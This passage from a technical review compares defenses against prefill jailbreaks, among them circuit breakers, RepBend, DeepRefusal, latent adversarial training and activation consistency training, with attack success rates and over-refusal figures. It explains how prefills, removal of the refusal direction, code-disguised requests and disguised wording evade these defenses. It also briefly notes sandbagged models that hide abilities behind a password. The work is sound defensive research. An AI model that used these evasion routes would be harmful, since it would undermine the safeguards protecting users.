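For Llama-3-8B, with α set to 10, the weights start near 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining. They reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through and end at 5 each. Training therefore focuses almost entirely on disrupting the harmful states at first, then puts increasing weight on preserving everything else. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to 20. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one data-center GPU.

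The rerouting loss rules out one direction but doesn't specify which other direction to take. In two dimensions, only two directions are perpendicular to (3, 4), but for a vector of 4,096 numbers, the perpendicular directions fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. The loss doesn't connect any of them to a refusal or to other sensible text. The layers after layer 20 keep their original weights but receive vectors unlike those they were trained to process. This largely explains why rerouted models produce gibberish.

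### Harmful answers without their requests

Llama-3's existing ability to refuse harmful requests complicated this training. When the model reads a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, its activations may partly reflect refusal. Rerouting those activations could damage its ability to refuse and miss the states that produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the request from examples in the circuit breaker set and keeping only the harmful answer.

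This makes the training data look a lot like a prefill. At the t-th token of such an answer, the model has processed t tokens of harmful text in its own turn that it did not write. Because the loss applies to each token of the text, one 200-token answer covers 200 prefill depths. Qi and colleagues' harmful-prefix training uses only one depth per example and trains the model to produce specific next words. Rerouting doesn't specify the next words, so developers don't have to decide where a refusal should begin.

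The training doesn't exactly match a real attack, where the request comes before the prefill and affects every later activation, and a short opening may consist mostly of polite agreement. Whether the training carries over has to be tested. On Llama-3, adding refusal-bypassing data to the circuit breaker set cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5% across six test settings. Prefilling was one of the six, but the average doesn't show how much of the drop came from it.

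### What happens during a forced opening

To see when rerouting takes effect, Zou and colleagues gave the original and rerouted versions of Llama-3 the same harmful opening and computed the cosine between their activations at each token. At layer 5, their activations stayed similar. From layer 10 on, where training had applied the loss, the cosines dropped sharply while the models were still processing the prefill. Both versions had identical tokens as input, so different wording cannot explain the gap. The activation vectors also often grew much longer, although no term in the rerouting loss controls length.

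Mistral-7B gave a similar result when the opening was plainly worded. When the opening disguised its key word, the change came only after the model had begun to write. The cosines then fell slightly, and the vectors in later layers became much longer. Zou and colleagues describe this later trigger as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer but lapsing into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful. Their few examples establish that rerouting can act during a prefill, but not how often it does. Because the timing depends on how the harmful content is phrased, disguised wording may be a weakness.

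Once rerouting triggers, the output can become incoherent. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which a rerouted Llama-3 begins a numbered list about a poison and then breaks down into isolated words such as "In" and "For". In another example, the same model complies with a request to distort a historical article, so rerouting doesn't trigger on every request classed as harmful in a benchmark.

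A user who sees broken text cannot tell whether it comes from a safety measure or a malfunction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, consider this a serious practical drawback wherever a clear refusal matters. Zou and colleagues suggest that the provider could detect the disturbed activations, stop the generation and show an explanation. They also mention steering harmful states toward a refusal direction or toward the token that ends a reply, but leave both to later work.

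### Which parts of the method matter

Zou and colleagues also tested two alternatives to the cosine loss. The first was the loss from RMU, an earlier method designed to make models forget dangerous knowledge, which pushes activations toward a fixed random vector. The second used a new random vector with positive entries at each step. On Llama-3, training with the RMU loss failed to converge. The second alternative did converge, but its average ASR was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, both alternatives did better than the cosine loss, with an ASR of 2.8% for RMU and 6.1% for the positive random vectors, compared with 7.0%. However, random targets generally reduced the model's abilities somewhat. These results favor the cosine loss because it trains reliably and does little damage to the model's abilities, but they don't show that it is the strongest defense on every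 model.

The retain set involves a similar trade-off. Leaving refusal examples out of it reduced Llama-3's average attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether rerouting carries over to kinds of harm missing from the training data. They split the harmful data into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Each Llama-3 model did well on its own category. Its results on the others depended on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category. So even if developers can ignore the form of the attack, their training data still has to cover the kinds of harm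 they want to block, and an unusual kind may not trigger the defense.

### The 2024 results

To test prefilling, Zou and colleagues started each reply with one generic sentence that agreed to the request and restated it. They scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked its results by hand. Circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against GCG still had a rate of 46.9%.

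The prefill gave the attacker little advantage over simply asking. The rerouted Mistral complied with 4.9% of harmful requests both with and without it, while Llama-3's rate rose from 1.2% without it to 3.3% with it. Forcing a reply to begin with a function call also became much less effective. Attacks that optimize the input vectors directly remained the strongest of those tested on Llama-3, at 9.6%. In the same paper, a monitor that stops generation when a classifier flags the activations achieved results fairly close to those of rerouting.

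Zou and colleagues also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its ASR was 0.0% under prefilling and every other attack except the one on input vectors, where it was 7.9%. It also scored slightly higher than the original Llama-3 on general ability. Because Cygnet combines several methods, these results do not show how much rerouting contributed.

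The 2024 test was fairly mild by current standards. Zou and colleagues noted that an opening containing part of the harmful answer could be more effective than their generic sentence. They also used one opening per request, while Struppek and colleagues later tried 115 on undefended models.

### Re-tests with short openings

Other groups have since repeated the prefill test while comparing rerouting with their own defenses. Yousefpour and colleagues tested both the published rerouted models and versions they trained themselves.

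| Test | Model | ASR without rerouting | ASR with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Yousefpour and colleagues, published model | Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 5.4% |
| Yousefpour and colleagues, published model | Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 3.3% |
| Yousefpour and colleagues, own training | Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 5.0% |
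| Yousefpour and colleagues, own training | Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 7.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 0.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 0.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 0.2% |

The agreement on the published models is reassuring but not very surprising, because Yousefpour and colleagues followed the original implementation of the attack. Their own training run on Llama-3 is more informative. The attack succeeded on 19 of 240 requests against the resulting model, compared with 8 against the published one, so the result depends somewhat on the data and settings. Xie and colleagues used a different mix of 500 harmful requests and found even lower rates on three of the four models.

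The good defenses now perform about equally well against short prefilled openings. In tests by Xie and colleagues, refusal training with harmful prefixes reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 3.0% on the same four models. A developer worried only about a sentence of forced agreement could use this simpler training, which also produces readable refusals.

Rerouting did less well in their tests of CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a programming task. The attack still succeeded on 45.7% of requests to the rerouted Llama-3, down from 87.1% without rerouting, and on 9.8% of requests to the rerouted Gemma-7B. Rerouting should still have a chance to act as the model writes, because Chua and colleagues found the harmful content detectable at that stage. But the answer takes the form of code, which may not resemble the harmful answers in the training set, so a defense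 that stops prefills can still fail when the harmful text looks different.

### The cost to ordinary use

Xie and colleagues also report that rerouting lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 75.44 to 42.84. They suggest that suppressing harmful activations disrupted the model's general language ability.

The figure is probably a mistake. Their table gives the rerouted Llama-3 and the rerouted Mistral identical scores of 58.82 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 42.84 on GSM8K. Two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both tests. The original Mistral scored 59.00 and 41.70, so the repeated scores fit Mistral well, and someone may have copied them into the Llama-3 row. Other measurements also suggest an error. Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3's GSM8K score went from 78.6 to 78.5 with rerouting. Yousefpour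 and colleagues measured 74.5 for the original, 74.5 for the published rerouted model and 76.0 for their own version. There is no good evidence that rerouting greatly reduces Llama-3's mathematical ability.

The evidence on over-refusal is more troubling. Zou and colleagues tested 500 harmless requests from real conversations and found that circuit breakers raised refusals from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. These figures include garbled replies, which they identified by how improbable the text was. Yousefpour and colleagues then tested the published models on harmless requests written to look like attacks. With circuit breakers, the share of requests answered fell from 92.0% to 52.4% on Llama-3 and from 100% to 82% on Mistral.

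On XSTest, by contrast, the published Llama-3 model scored 85.8, slightly above the original's 85.1. The difference probably arises because XSTest was part of the retain set, so training explicitly preserved the model's behavior on that kind of prompt. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence about over-refusal in a model trained on the original data. Over-refusal does seem fixable, since the version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained on a more varied set of harmless and harmful prompts answered 89.2% of the attack-like harmless requests, though it also had the higher prefill ASR of 7.9%.

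### Longer prefills

A prefill that already contains several paragraphs of a harmful answer is a harder test, and training on complete harmful answers should help most here. Yang and colleagues ran this test in an appendix to their paper on steering. They had an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 answer each harmful request, then used the first 500 tokens of each answer as the prefill for the model under test. The ranges below cover three benchmarks.

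| Model and defense | ASR, one-sentence opening | ASR, 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 54.1–65.2% | 88.0–90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful-prefix training | 0.3–1.0% | 56.0–66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rerouting | 1.0–1.9% | 0.0–3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no defense | 64.2–79.0% | 83.0–91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, harmful-prefix training | 0.0–0.6% | 4.0–18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, rerouting | 0.0–1.0% | 0.6–4.2% |

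On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful-prefix training and rerouting look equally good against a short prefilled opening. With 500 forced tokens, harmful-prefix training fails on more than half the requests, while rerouting does about as well as before. This result is the best evidence so far for acting on activations instead of on the words of a refusal. It fits the argument that each token of a harmful training answer acts as a prefill of a different length.

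Rerouting increases refusals of harmless requests, at least for the smaller model. On OKTest, a set of safe prompts designed to provoke refusals, Qwen3.5-4B refused 11.7% of prompts without a defense and 29.0% with rerouting. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose much less, from 22.0% to 24.7%.

The experiment covers two fairly small models, with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off, and one long prefill per request. A single source wrote all the prefills in a plain, direct style, and nobody adjusted them to avoid triggering the rerouting. An attacker could try many prefills, or disguise the harmful words, as in the Mistral example, where the trigger came late. The results also stop at 500 tokens, so they don't cover an attacker who forces thousands of tokens.

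### When gibberish counts as safety

The judge in the long-prefill test checked only for harmful content in the new text. Its instructions exclude vague answers and require the text to carry out the harmful request, so a string of random words counts as a failed attack. This is a reasonable measure of what the attacker gets, since random words are useless to someone who wants working instructions. But Yang and colleagues report no measure of coherence for the rerouted models, so their figures do not show whether the models refused or produced incoherent text.

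The larger problem is that a broken model also has a low ASR. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) design their evaluation around this problem. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan Chase and propose a rival defense, retrained rerouting and five other published methods on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Besides harm, they measured coherence (the share of responses free of gibberish, endless repetition and broken fragments) and directness (the share that answer the question).

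Rerouting reduced the harm score on Mistral-7B to 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than their own method did. But only 62.1% of that model's responses were coherent. Ranked by harm alone, it would have looked like the better defense. To prevent this, Brugere and colleagues combine the measurements into one score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

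The middle factor takes a minimum, so a low refusal rate on harmless requests cannot offset incoherent text. Many other formulas are possible, but this one penalizes a broken model.

In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting with the published settings did almost nothing. The harm score under a short prefill was 0.098, compared with 0.101 for the original model, and the scores under the four other attacks, which edit the weights, were also nearly the same or slightly worse. Coherence stayed at 99%. This suggests that the training never produced a working defense for the attacks to overcome.

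The combined score rose from 0.251 to 0.583 on Mistral-7B and from 0.376 to 0.766 on Llama-3.2-1B, but changed by about 0.05 or less on each of the other six models. When Brugere and colleagues searched over 100 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the best rerouted version reached 0.763, up from 0.459. So the method can work on that model, but a developer who copies the published settings may get no protection or a damaged model. Measuring ASR alone would reveal the missing protection but not the damage. The combined scores mostly reflect weight-editing attacks, since prefilling is only one of the five attacks, so they are better evidence of how reliably the training works than of how well it holds against prefills.

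*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes a more direct check for the second failure, the benign garble rate, which is the share of replies to safe prompts that a gibberish detector flags. The detector combines a trained classifier with simple rules, such as whether a single token makes up more than a quarter of the text. An over-refusal test that searches for refusal phrases would miss these garbled replies because they contain none.

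Multiple-choice exams can miss the damage too. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original, so rerouting had blocked the ability without erasing it. According to the same paper, rerouting also corrupts free-running text, which a test that reads a single answer token doesn't check. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a rerouted model still writes normally. GSM8K is better evidence because the model has to write out several steps, but it covers only mathematics.

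### Representation bending

Later variants try to give the harmful states somewhere better to go. Yousefpour and colleagues call theirs representation bending, or RepBend. It also trains low-rank adapters against a frozen copy, with a loss of four terms:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · cos(A_u) + γ · KL

Here v_s is the change in the model's activations on safe text, including refusals of harmful requests, and v_u is the change on harmful answers. The first term keeps safe activations close to their original values, and the second pushes harmful ones away from theirs. In the third, cos(A_u) is the average cosine similarity among the new activations on harmful requests, whether a harmful answer or a refusal follows. Yousefpour and colleagues raise this similarity so that the model gives one consistent refusal instead of random text. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the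 model's word predictions on safe text close to the original ones.

In the earlier example, moving a harmful state from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the rerouting loss unchanged, but it increases the distance by 5 and so improves RepBend's second term. The rerouting loss also stops improving once the states are perpendicular, while the distance in RepBend can keep growing. This may partly explain why Yousefpour and colleagues found RepBend sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights on the four terms. For Llama-3, removing the third term sharply increased harmful responses, while any moderate weight on it worked about equally well.

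RepBend's gain over rerouting against short prefills depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 2 of 240 requests with RepBend and on 13 with the published rerouted model. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 10 with RepBend and 8 with rerouting, a difference too small to be meaningful. Yousefpour and colleagues did not report prefill results for the two other models they trained, the larger of which had 14 billion parameters.

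RepBend only partly solves the problem of gibberish. When users asked the RepBend version of Llama-3 for harmful content directly, it nearly always refused in full sentences, and only 3 of 320 replies were garbled. Mistral produced more garbled text, perhaps because it started out less safe and needed stronger bending. But when the researchers prefilled the first words of a harmful answer, the Llama-3 version produced random, low-confidence tokens, much as a rerouted model does. The loss term meant to produce a consistent refusal seems to work much less well when an attacker, rather than the model, writes the opening.

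## Can training make refusal persist after a forced opening?

Some researchers try to make a model refuse even after a forced opening. During fine-tuning, they disturb the model's activations in a way that would normally make it comply, and train it to refuse anyway. If this works against prefills, the user gets a readable refusal instead of the gibberish that can result from disrupting the harmful text. The hard part is finding a disturbance that resembles what a prefill does to the model.

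### Training with the refusal direction removed

Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing a single direction from a model's activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that common jailbreaks work in much the same way. They ran four attacks, including GCG, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared the activations at the end of each harmful request with and without the attack. On average, the attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues reset the component along that direction to its average for harmful requests without an attack, the attacks largely stopped working.

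Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, sometimes removing the refusal direction from its activations. The training data also includes harmless requests with ordinary answers. Because fine-tuning changes the activations, Yu and colleagues recompute the direction for each layer every four steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method that searches for GCG strings during training takes more than 2,500 times as many.

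ReFAT made removing the refusal direction a much less effective attack. The attack success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates barely changed. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts.

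Yu and colleagues did not test prefills, and ReFAT may not stop them because it disturbs the activations on the request, which a prefill cannot change. The closest evidence is a few sample replies generated with the refusal direction removed. The ReFAT version of Llama-3 opened in a chatty tone and then declined, while the original model opened the same way and then gave instructions. However, recovering from its own friendly first sentence is easier for a model than breaking off an answer that an attacker has begun. Some GCG strings still worked against ReFAT, often by pushing the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

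### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, combines removal of the refusal direction with harmful-prefix training. They first find one refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. They found that recomputing the direction during training gave unstable results, so they fix one unit vector r̂ in advance and use it at every layer.

Training then removes the refusal direction r̂ at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Each layer is selected with probability p, and each token within a selected layer is also selected with probability p. Only the selected activations lose their component along r̂. At the recommended p = 0.5, any given activation has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of losing it. The removal covers tokens in both the request and the reply. Because only some activations are changed, traces of the refusal signal remain at other tokens and layers, and the model can learn to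 rebuild a refusal from them.

The training text includes harmful prefixes, each with a length that Xie and colleagues draw at random from 20 to 25 tokens. The loss has the same two terms and weights as Qi and colleagues' method, except that both terms use the disturbed activations, and the term for replies without a prefix covers refusals of harmful requests as well as ordinary answers to harmless ones. Xie and colleagues train low-rank adapters on 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 borderline prompts meant to limit over-refusal. Training takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

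They tested four models on 500 harmful requests. The table compares DeepRefusal with harmful-prefix training on the same data.

| Model | Prefill ASR, no defense | Prefill ASR, harmful-prefix training | Prefill ASR, DeepRefusal | Direction-removal ASR, no defense | Direction-removal ASR, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 36.9% |
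| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

DeepRefusal nearly eliminates successful prefills, but harmful-prefix training already prevented most of them. Its larger gain is against an attacker who removes the refusal direction, with Llama-2 as the exception. Removing the original model's direction from the defended Llama-2 never worked, but removing a direction recomputed from the defended model worked on 36.9% of requests. Training may therefore have partly moved refusal to a new direction instead of making it independent of any single one. On Llama-3, the attack almost always failed, even with directions found by other methods, including the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues.

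DeepRefusal's results against CodeAttack also depend on the model. It cut the attack's success rate to 0.2% or less on three models, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral.

### Which part stops the prefill

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with the direction removed but without harmful prefixes. Comparing this model with their other baselines separates the effects of removing the direction and adding the prefixes.

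| Training on Llama-3-8B | ASR, prefill | ASR, direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Refusals after harmful prefixes | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals with the direction removed | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part protects against the attack it imitates but does almost nothing against the other. Removing the direction left the model as vulnerable to prefills as ordinary refusal training did. Protection against prefills came from including harmful prefixes in the training text, which requires no access to activations.

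This is evidence against the idea that every jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction. If a prefill did only that, a model trained to refuse without the direction should have resisted it. A likely explanation is that, without harmful prefixes, every refusal in the training data starts at the first token of the reply. The model learns to start refusing under harder conditions but gets no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. Kwon's evidence that prefills work largely through ordinary continuation supports this explanation. More training on ordinary refusals can even make a model more vulnerable, as it did for Llama-2, whose prefill ASR rose from 30.1% to 64.5%.

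Another variant recomputed the direction during training, following ReFAT, and had a prefill ASR of 76.2%. The variant differs from ReFAT in other ways, so this isn't a fair test of ReFAT. The result is also odd because, if the variant kept the harmful prefixes, as its description implies, its ASR should have been close to the 3.0% achieved with those prefixes alone. Either the unstable directions undid the prefixes' effect or the run differed in some other way.

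### How much removal is worth its cost

Raising p makes the disturbance more frequent. Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B with the harmful prefixes in place and measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts.

| p | Chance that an activation loses the direction | ASR, prefill | ASR, direction removal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
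| 0.3 | 9% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

For prefills, p = 0.1 does as well as any higher setting, with four more refusals in 200 prompts. Protection against direction removal appears only at p = 0.5 and above, where over-refusal starts to climb. An attacker needs access to the activations to remove the direction, so a company that only hosts its model would have little reason to accept the extra over-refusal. Small differences in these figures don't mean much, because the direction-removal ASR at p = 0.5 is 3.3% in this run but 0.2% in the main results.

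DeepRefusal's effect on over-refusal varies between models. Compared with harmful-prefix training alone, DeepRefusal refused more harmless prompts on Llama-3 (29.0% versus 20.0%), about as many on Gemma, and far fewer on Llama-2 (21.5% versus 43.0%) and Mistral (8.5% versus 36.0%). Xie and colleagues give no rates for the undefended models, so their claim that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase over-refusal is hard to check.

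Knowledge and arithmetic scores mostly held steady. Llama-3 went from 63.8 to 63.6 on MMLU and from 75.4 to 72.4 on GSM8K. Conversation quality declined more, as MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to nearly 1 point out of 10 on all four models. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered them by 0.3 to 1.2 points, so much of the loss probably comes from the data rather than from removing the direction.

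It is unknown whether DeepRefusal works against long prefills. Its training prefixes are at most 25 tokens long, compared with 100 in Qi and colleagues' method, and Xie and colleagues measured the effect of prefill length only on undefended models. In Yang and colleagues' 500-token test, harmful-prefix training failed on more than half of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. DeepRefusal might do better because it also trains the model to handle a weak refusal signal during the reply, and long prefills weaken that signal. But if stopping partway through an answer is a separate skill, as the comparison above suggests, training on a narrow range of prefix lengths is a poor way to teach it.

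Prefixes can also differ in wording. Brugere and colleagues train their rival defense on 86 affirmative openers and sensibly test it on others, which covers new phrasing but not greater depth.

### Optimized disturbances

Instead of choosing one direction in advance, a developer can search for the disturbance that does the most damage. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, do this at every training step. In simplified form, latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates between two problems:

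1. Find the disturbance δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses despite δ.

For Llama models, the training adds perturbations at four layers, only at the prompt tokens. The attack and the defense aim for different replies, so neither reply's tokens would be suitable.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, prefill attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time without a defense, 13.5% with refusal training, and 6.8% with latent adversarial training (LAT) added. The LAT version also included adversarial training on the input vectors, so the improvement over refusal training can't be attributed to LAT alone. They warn that their judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. In Xie and colleagues' tests, prefills never succeeded against the LAT version of the same model.

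These results are surprising at first, because LAT disturbs only the prompt and its training includes no refusals after harmful prefixes. The underlying refusal training may partly explain them. Xie and colleagues' ordinary refusal training raises the probability of refusals, and it had little effect on prefills. Sheshadri and colleagues' version also lowers the probability of the paired harmful answers. The loss on a harmful answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it, so this second term trains the model at many points in the answer. That would make the model less likely to continue from those points, though it would not teach it to refuse there. Nobody has isolated this effect, but it would explain why the two kinds of refusal training gave such different results.

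LAT doesn't protect against removal of the refusal direction. That attack worked on 91.0% of requests in Xie and colleagues' test, compared with 92.5% on the undefended model, and on 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' test, compared with 53.3%. Training with the direction removed and no harmful prefixes has the opposite weakness.

Three groups found that LAT lowers Llama-3's MMLU score by about two points. Xie and colleagues also report that its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 60.4. Their GSM8K figure for rerouting was probably a copying error, but the LAT figure matches no other row in the table, so there is less reason to dismiss it. Over-refusal was 28.5%, about the same as for DeepRefusal. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal. Their model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but those requests resembled the harmful ones only in style. They describe LAT as hard to tune, and all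 of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Tying refusal to recognized harm

Under a prefill, the harmfulness signal outlasts the refusal signal, which suggests training the two to rise together. *HARC* by Chua and colleagues attempts this. It uses a harmfulness direction at the end of the request, a refusal direction at the template token that follows, and another pair of directions computed from the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For a harmful example, with cosine similarities c_harm and c_ref to the two directions in a pair, the loss is

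max(0, 0.5 − c_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − c_ref)

Suppose a disguised request has a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1. The harmfulness term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises the refusal cosine until it reaches 0.5. For harmless examples, the loss penalizes either cosine when it is positive. Other terms train the model on refusal text and keep its predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones. Training changes the harmfulness and refusal directions, so Chua and colleagues update them every 200 steps.

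Despite its name, the "coupling" loss rewards the harmfulness and refusal signals separately, so a model could satisfy it without making refusal depend on harmfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training, with only the refusal text and the term that preserves harmless behavior, lowered the average harm score over three attacks from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the coupling terms still helped, lowering the score to about 0.12.

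Chua and colleagues call their measure an attack success rate, but their appendix defines it as a judge's average score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the average over four attacks that rewrite the request, along with CodeAttack, the one HARC handles worst. The last two columns show refusal rates on two over-refusal tests.

| Model | Average harm score | CodeAttack harm score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
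|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

On the small models, HARC has the best balance of any method in this section, with less over-refusal on XSTest than the original models and almost no change in average ability. Rerouting had a slightly higher harm score than HARC on Llama-3.1-8B (0.120) and a much higher one on Qwen2.5-7B (0.509). On larger models, HARC increases refusals of harmless prompts on both tests. Chua and colleagues describe these refusal rates as close to the original, but one rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

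CodeAttack shows a limit of the approach. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss can only amplify an existing signal, and requests disguised as code barely activate either direction. HARC should handle a plain harmful request with a prefill much better, because the harmfulness signal is strong from the start. But Chua and colleagues tested neither prefills nor attacks designed to defeat HARC. The refusal text in the training data starts at the beginning of the reply, the arrangement that left Xie and colleagues' model open to prefills. The coupling also covers only 32 tokens of the reply, so a long prefill would take the model well past the positions it was trained on.

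### Holding the state before the reply

A prefill can't alter the activations at the template tokens just before the reply, which makes them a promising place to put a defense. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train models at those tokens. Each training pair consists of a plain harmful request and a disguised version that gets the model to comply. The two prompts end in the same template tokens, typically about six, which close the user's turn and open the model's reasoning. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimizes

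Σₗ Σₜ ‖hₗ,ₜ(disguised request) − h⁰ₗ,ₜ(plain request)‖²

over all layers l and shared tokens t, where h comes from the model in training and h⁰ from a frozen copy of the original. The model learns to enter its reply in the same state whether or not the request is disguised. The same loss on harmless prompts keeps ordinary behavior in place. ACT needs no example refusals, and Shah and colleagues used only about 100 harmful pairs per model.

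They compared it with output training on the same pairs, which trains the model to reproduce its original reply to the plain request, including the reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each defended model to rewrite requests. An attack counted as successful if any of 40 attempts at a request worked.

| Model | Adaptive ASR, no defense | Adaptive ASR, output training | Adaptive ASR, ACT | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, ACT |
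|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9 | 70.1 |

The attackers trained directly against the defended models, which makes this a harder test of disguised requests than most. ACT reduces general ability more than any other method here, lowering MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for output training. MMLU contains few requests that look dangerous but aren't, so it barely measures over-refusal.

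To test forced reasoning, Shah and colleagues collected disguised requests that the undefended model answered, along with the reasoning it wrote. They prefilled the defended model's response with that reasoning and let the model write the final answer. With ACT, all five models refused at least 98% of the time, while models with output training often followed the prefilled reasoning. ACT training included no prefilled reasoning, so this is the clearest case of protection extending to forced text unlike the training data. Shah and colleagues suggest that ACT settles the decision to refuse before the reasoning begins, whereas output training makes refusal depend on the model's usual reasoning, which the attacker has replaced.

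It is still hard to say how much of the resistance comes from ACT, because there is no test of the undefended models on plain requests with the same reasoning inserted. ACT's target is the original model's state after a plain request, and some original models may already resist compliant reasoning in that state. Struppek and colleagues saw this kind of resistance in the undefended GPT-OSS-120B, which was much less vulnerable to prefilled reasoning than to a prefilled final answer.

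The scoring also deserves some caution, because Shah and colleagues identified refusals with a heuristic instead of judging the whole answer for harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) shows that an early sign of refusal can be misleading. After harmful fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter code model still produced harmful content on 52 of 68 requests where its initial preference for refusing was fairly strong. ACT models haven't had that fine-tuning, and Shah and colleagues' sample reply is a genuine refusal, but a harm judge would settle whether the other answers counted as refusals are too.

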